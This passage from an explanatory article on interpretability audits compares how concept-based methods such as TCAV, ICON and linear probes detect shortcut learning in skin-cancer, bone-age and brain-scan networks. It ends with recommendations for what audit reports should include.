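The TCAV scores did not reveal this. Many were consistent across layers, and the irregular features scored high for melanoma, as a dermatologist would expect. But the scores obtained with random negatives were similar, even though some of those classifiers were hardly better than guessing. One possible reason is that irregular features are more common in melanomas. If half of the positive images and only a fifth of the negative ones showed melanomas, the pattern CAV would include 30% of the effect of melanoma on the activations. The feature would then probably score high even if the network ignored it. Nicolson and colleagues concluded that neither set of clinical vectors could produce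 meaningful TCAV scores.

They trusted the artefact vectors more, but the results for these were also largely inconclusive. The score for rulers was positive at one layer and negative at a later one, although the classifiers at the two layers differed in accuracy by less than one percentage point. The vector for dark borders responded mainly to the top of the image. Randomly flipping the probe images made the artefact classifiers more accurate and made more of their scores significant, but the evidence that the network used dark corners remained weak.

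Other audits have reached different conclusions about rulers. Yan and colleagues found that their network often used rulers to predict that a lesion was benign. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) reports that a melanoma model used a measurement scale slightly more for melanoma than for other diagnoses, and relied strongly on red skin and blue band-aids for the other diagnoses. Both findings about rulers may be right, because the networks were different. An auditor cannot assume that an artefact has the same effect in a new network as in one already tested.

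### An artefact the network had never seen

Researchers can test an explanation method against a known answer by pasting an artefact into the images. In the experiment described earlier, Rane and colleagues found that linear probes assigned up to 12% of the total importance to a microscope artefact that was absent from the network's training images. ICON assigned it less than 1% in the last two layers, even when the artefact's correlation with melanoma reached 0.94.

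A second test used a network that had learned to rely somewhat on the microscope artefact, and added a timestamp that was absent from the network's training data. ICON gave the timestamp a score below 1%, even when the two artefacts had a correlation of 0.95. The score from classifier-based CAVs ranged from 0.5% to 11% across datasets.

A method that gave every artefact a score of zero would pass both tests, so Rane and colleagues also trained nine networks on images with the microscope artefact in 10 to 90% of the melanomas. The 10% network was 0.2 percentage points more accurate on images with the same share of artefacts as its training images than on clean ones. For the 90% network, the difference was 7.0 points. From the 10% network to the 90% network, ICON's score for the artefact at the output rose from about zero to 43% of the importance it assigned to all listed concepts and diagnoses.

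The audits of these networks all used data in which the artefact and melanoma had a correlation of only 0.30. An auditor whose images resemble the training data may face a much higher correlation. Suppose the correlation is 0.94 and an output depends almost equally on the two concepts, but slightly more on melanoma. ICON gives shared variance to the stronger concept, so it would assign about 97% of the output to melanoma and 3% to the artefact. In strongly correlated data, a low ICON score for an artefact is therefore weak evidence that the network ignores it.

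That zero is the correct answer is also an assumption. A network can respond to an artefact it has never seen, for example if the artefact looks like a feature the network has learned. Comparing the network's outputs for the same images with and without the artefact would show whether this happened.

### Binge drinking

Rane and colleagues also audited two networks for which nobody knew the correct answer. Both audits used brain scans from UK Biobank, a large British health study, and 30 concepts covering demographics, income, employment, physical and mental health, cognitive tests and scanner settings.

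The first network had to distinguish people who binge drink at least weekly from people who never do. Earlier research had found that scans could predict binge drinking in adolescents, and this experiment tested whether they could also do so in middle-aged and older people. The network was right 60.0% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. ICON attributed about 40% of the output's variance to sex, more than to any other concept. Binge drinking itself explained almost no additional variance. A linear probe also ranked sex highly, but it assigned importance to binge drinking, body mass index and a history of addiction too, so its results left open whether the network had found a real sign of drinking.

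To check, Rane and colleagues drew another sample of about 6,000 people in which sex and binge drinking were uncorrelated. A network trained on this sample was right only 53.3% of the time. Changing the network's design made little difference. When a different kind of network was trained on the original sample, sex still explained about 46% of its output.

In the original sample, sex and binge drinking had a correlation of 0.23, and each divided people into roughly equal halves. Guessing binge drinking from sex alone would therefore be right about 61.5% of the time, and the network did no better.

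The low score for binge drinking is weaker evidence against the network than the large share explained by sex and the results of retraining. Predictions that are right 60% of the time have a correlation of about 0.2 with the truth, so binge drinking could explain only about 4% of the variance in such predictions, even if the network relied entirely on a real sign of it.

However, retraining tests a new network, not the one under audit. A more direct check would test whether the original network can distinguish drinkers from non-drinkers among men and women separately. The remaining 3.3 percentage points above chance could come from a weak sign of drinking, from another correlated concept or partly from luck, since the test set had only about 1,200 people. The concept list contained no anatomical measurements, so the audit does not show which differences between men's and women's brains the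 network used.

### Brain age

The second network estimated people's ages from their scans. The difference between this estimate and a person's real age is called the brain-age gap, and researchers hope that it shows how far disease has aged the brain. The gap would be misleading if it partly reflected income or scanner settings. The network was trained on scans from 10,000 people without neurological or psychiatric diagnoses, and its estimates for 5,000 other people were off by 2.89 years on average.

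ICON attributed about 77% of the output's variance to real age and less than 1% to the other concepts combined, leaving about 22% unexplained. It detected no substantial shortcut. The linear probe gave high scores to many concepts, several of which correlate with age.

Rane and colleagues ran two tests on the five concepts that each method ranked highest after age, which made eight concepts in total. For the first test, they drew two groups of people with the same ages. The concept was uncorrelated with age in one group and kept its usual correlation in the other. If the network used the concept as a clue to age, its error should be larger in the first group. For the second test, they checked whether the network's estimates were still related to the concept after accounting for age and the other seven concepts, and counted a P value below 0.00625 as significant.

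| Concept | ICON share (rank) | Probe score (rank) | Change in error, years | P value, second test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date of scan | 0.4% (1) | 0.001 | Not possible | Below 0.001 |
| Reaction time | 0.1% (2) | 0.082 (3) | +0.010 | Below 0.001 |
| Frequency of alcohol use | 0.1% (3) | 0.007 | −0.031 | Below 0.001 |
| Scanner table position | 0.1% (4) | 0.000 | −0.069 | 0.48 |
| Systolic blood pressure | 0.1% (5) | 0.072 (5) | +0.038 | 0.0065 |
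| Household income | 0.0% | 0.072 (4) | +0.024 | 0.011 |
| Sex | 0.0% | 0.108 (2) | −0.002 | 0.44 |
| Employment status | 0.0% | 0.360 (1) | Not possible | 0.15 |

None of the changes in error was significant, and the largest was about 25 days. The second test found small but significant relationships for exactly the three concepts that ICON ranked highest. Of the probe's five concepts, only reaction time was significant.

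These results support ICON's ranking, but some were close and the testing was incomplete. Blood pressure missed the threshold by a tiny margin. The first test could not be run for date of scan or employment status, the two methods' top-ranked concepts, because some age groups had nobody in some categories. For example, nobody in the youngest groups was retired. The other 22 concepts went through neither test.

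The 77% for age mostly reflects the network's accuracy. Age would explain about three quarters of the variance in any estimates this accurate, whatever features they came from, and ICON also attributes to age the variance that age shares with weaker concepts. The remaining 23% matters more for the brain-age gap, because it is the part of the estimates that age does not explain. The 30 concepts account for less than one of those 23 percentage points, so they explain very little of the gap, at least linearly. The other 22 points could reflect disease, an unlisted shortcut or ordinary error.

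Even a confirmed relationship may not be a shortcut. If heavy drinking ages the brain, the estimates should be linked to alcohol use, since the gap is meant to detect such effects. A link with the scan date is harder to explain medically and more likely to be an artefact.

### Concepts missing from the list

An audit that tests a fixed set of concepts can miss a shortcut outside that set. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, trained networks to estimate bone age from hand x-rays where every pre-puberty image carried a hospital tag. In the networks they called faulty, adding the tag to an image from another age group changed the prediction to "before puberty" more than 85% of the time.

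TCAV revealed the reliance on the tag when the tag was one of the tested concepts. When Adebayo and colleagues compared only the scores for clinical concepts, they found no significant difference between a faulty network and a normal one. They did not detect another network's reliance on a blurred background, even when they tested for blur.

They also asked 200 people to rate, from 1 to 5, how likely they would be to recommend a dog-breed classifier. Among people who saw TCAV scores, the median rating for a faulty model was 3 without a warning about possible shortcuts and 2 with one. But the warning also lowered the rating for a sound model from 4 to 3. The warning may have made people more suspicious in general without helping them tell the two models apart.

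A missing concept can also appear under another concept's name. Janizek, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models*, audited models that answer questions about images. They used a separate model to score how well each of 20,000 common English words and a list of dermatological terms matched each photograph, then fitted concept vectors to these scores. "Tattoo" and "purpura/petechiae" (spots of bleeding under the skin) were among the concepts that most increased the predicted probability of cancer.

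The photographs with the highest readings for both vectors showed blue or purple ink, which dermatologists often use to mark lesions for biopsy. An auditor who read only the labels could have concluded that the vectors represented a clinical sign. To confirm that the model responded to ink, Janizek and colleagues drew coloured dots on generated images of plain skin. The dots raised the predicted probability of cancer on both light and dark skin. When the prompt included example cases, they did so only on dark skin, as the vectors had suggested. The findings of an audit with one prompt may therefore not hold for another.

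ICON's unexplained share only partly protects against this kind of mistake. Suppose someone auditing the model that depends only on eyeglasses lists age but forgets eyeglasses. If the correlation between the two is 0.8, ICON would assign 64% of the output to age and leave 36% unexplained. The more strongly a missing concept correlates with a listed one, the less of its effect appears in the unexplained share.

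Looking for artefacts before choosing the concepts can help. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues, 2025) describes methods that pick out images with unusual explanations for experts to inspect. Once the experts have identified an artefact, a CAV fitted to those images can rank the rest, which helps people find and label more examples. Pahde and colleagues warn that searching for directions without labels may not find one that matches the artefact. Some features are also hard to separate from valid ones. For example, a network's representation of colours that indicate a particular lesion may be entangled with natural skin tone.

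### What an auditor should report

An audit report should include the correlations among all concepts in the auditing data, the correlation between each concept and the outcome, and the number of images for each rare combination. In the binge-drinking audit, a single correlation of 0.23 shows that sex alone could account for the network's accuracy.

If the training data are available, the report should give their correlations too, because a difference between the training and auditing data can reverse a finding. Janizek and colleagues tested this with simple shapes, using a feature that made a label less likely in the training data but more likely in the auditing data. Their vectors gave the correct direction of influence in 92% of cases, compared with 18% for a method that only correlated features with outputs.

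The auditor should also state which images served as negatives, repeat the analysis with a second set of negatives, and publish the classifiers' accuracy and the similarities between concept vectors for both sets. Nicolson and colleagues could not tell which negatives Yan and colleagues had used. Similarities are especially informative for concepts with opposite meanings, because the auditor knows in advance that their vectors should differ.

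Audits should report the unexplained share of the variance next to the scores for every layer, because scores rescaled to add up to 100% can make the list of concepts look nearly complete. Rane and colleagues rescaled the scores this way when they compared ICON with other methods on the skin-cancer networks. Without rescaling, the listed artefacts and diagnoses left about 80% or more of the variance unexplained at every hidden layer, and about 55% at the output of the network trained on images without the microscope artefact.

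The report should also describe any separate tests of ICON's findings and name the concepts that could not be tested separately. For example, employment status had an ICON share of zero, but the auditing data did not allow a test of whether the network used it as a clue to age.
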